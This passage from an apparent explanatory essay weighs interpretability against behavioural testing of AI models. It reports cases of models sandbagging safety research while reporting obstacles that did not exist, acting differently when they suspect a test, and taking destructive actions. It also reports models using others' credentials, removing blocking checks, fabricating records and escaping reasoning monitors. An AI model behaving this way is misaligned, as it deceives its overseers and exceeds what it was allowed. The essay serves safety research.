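Some examinations of internals already affect how laboratories judge their models. In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety, for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had tested the model's behaviour in the usual way, then repeated several of the tests while suppressing its internal representations of evaluation awareness. The general technique is called steering. In its simplest form it replaces the network's internal numbers h with

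h′ = h − αv,

where v is the pattern associated with recognising a test and α sets how much of it to remove.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the result in *Claude Opus 4.6*. With the pattern suppressed, the model cooperated modestly more often with misuse and with harmful instructions from the businesses deploying it, while results on other tests changed little. Anthropic concluded that the model might be more willing to assist harmful misuse in realistic conditions than its behaviour in the ordinary tests suggested. Suppressing the pattern also did less to reduce awareness that the model didn't put into words, so those tests may have understated the problem by more than this experiment showed.

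Anthropic offers another reading, in which suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the same suspicion would also protect people in real use. The two readings lead to different predictions about real use, which is what Lee and colleagues ask of an interpretation. A comparison like Hsu and Arnesen's could help decide between them, and Mowshowitz says this shouldn't be very difficult to test.

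In a later case, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions during testing to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 summary that interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them. If so, telling the model more clearly what it may not do might not be enough to prevent them, and engineers could not have learned this from the actions alone.

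Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the readouts connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A critic who posts as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives almost no idea whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how to adjust the audit results. Another model also assigned the scores, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) warns that evaluators from the same family as the model they judge may share its assumptions.

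### Why behaviour may still be the better evidence

Researchers who examine a model's internals still have to connect what they find to the model's actions, which behavioural tests measure directly. The forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes further than Krishnan and argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, there is probably a better way to do it without it.

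OpenAI's findings about its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, support this view. According to OpenAI's November 2026 report, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers had noticed the model abandoning working solutions on safety research and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then built matched coding tasks and presented them either as safety research or as work on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for this kind of comparison, because a model that suspects a test will probably do so in both versions.

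The test did not show why the model underperformed. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said that they had no evidence the underperformance was strategic, and that the model might consider the tasks suspect without wanting to refuse them openly. Even without knowing the cause, OpenAI could measure the problem and can measure whether a fix works.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes behavioural methods much broader than a fixed set of questions. The company also monitors models during training and use, and runs adversarial audits in which other AI agents search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user.

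Monitoring real use largely avoids the difficulty of building a realistic test, but it detects a failure only after it has begun. That is acceptable when an agent edits a file and someone can restore yesterday's copy, but when the first failure may do permanent damage, developers have to rely on what they can learn beforehand. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Examining a model's internals is most useful for these irreversible failures, even if it finds only some of the faults that testing misses.

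OpenAI is now having outsiders check both kinds of evidence. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four assessors. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Another will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised.

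### How far written reasoning can be relied on

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Unlike most explanations, the text is part of the calculation, because the model uses its earlier words to produce later ones, but much of the calculation never appears in it. Nanda expects the text to be most informative on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, which probably require written intermediate steps.

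OpenAI describes monitoring a model's written reasoning as a practical safeguard today, as long as the text stays informative and legible. So it tries not to train models strongly on what their reasoning should look like, and it reports in its system cards how well monitoring works. But in most of the sessions where Astra underperformed, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI also found monitoring less dependable in some tests of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 doesn't always put its awareness of a test into words.

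In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz expects that monitoring a model's written reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He grants that monitors that check both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence when it reveals a problem, but finding no problem in it is only weak evidence that none exists.

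The same caution applies to the reasons given to people affected by a decision. If a bank used a language model to refuse a loan, the model could write a clear explanation citing the applicant's debts even if they had not affected the result. Before the bank could honestly give the debts as a reason, it would have to change the debt figure and run the model again, several times if its answers vary, to see whether the result changed. Amodei notes that the legal duty to explain mortgage decisions is already an obstacle to using such models.
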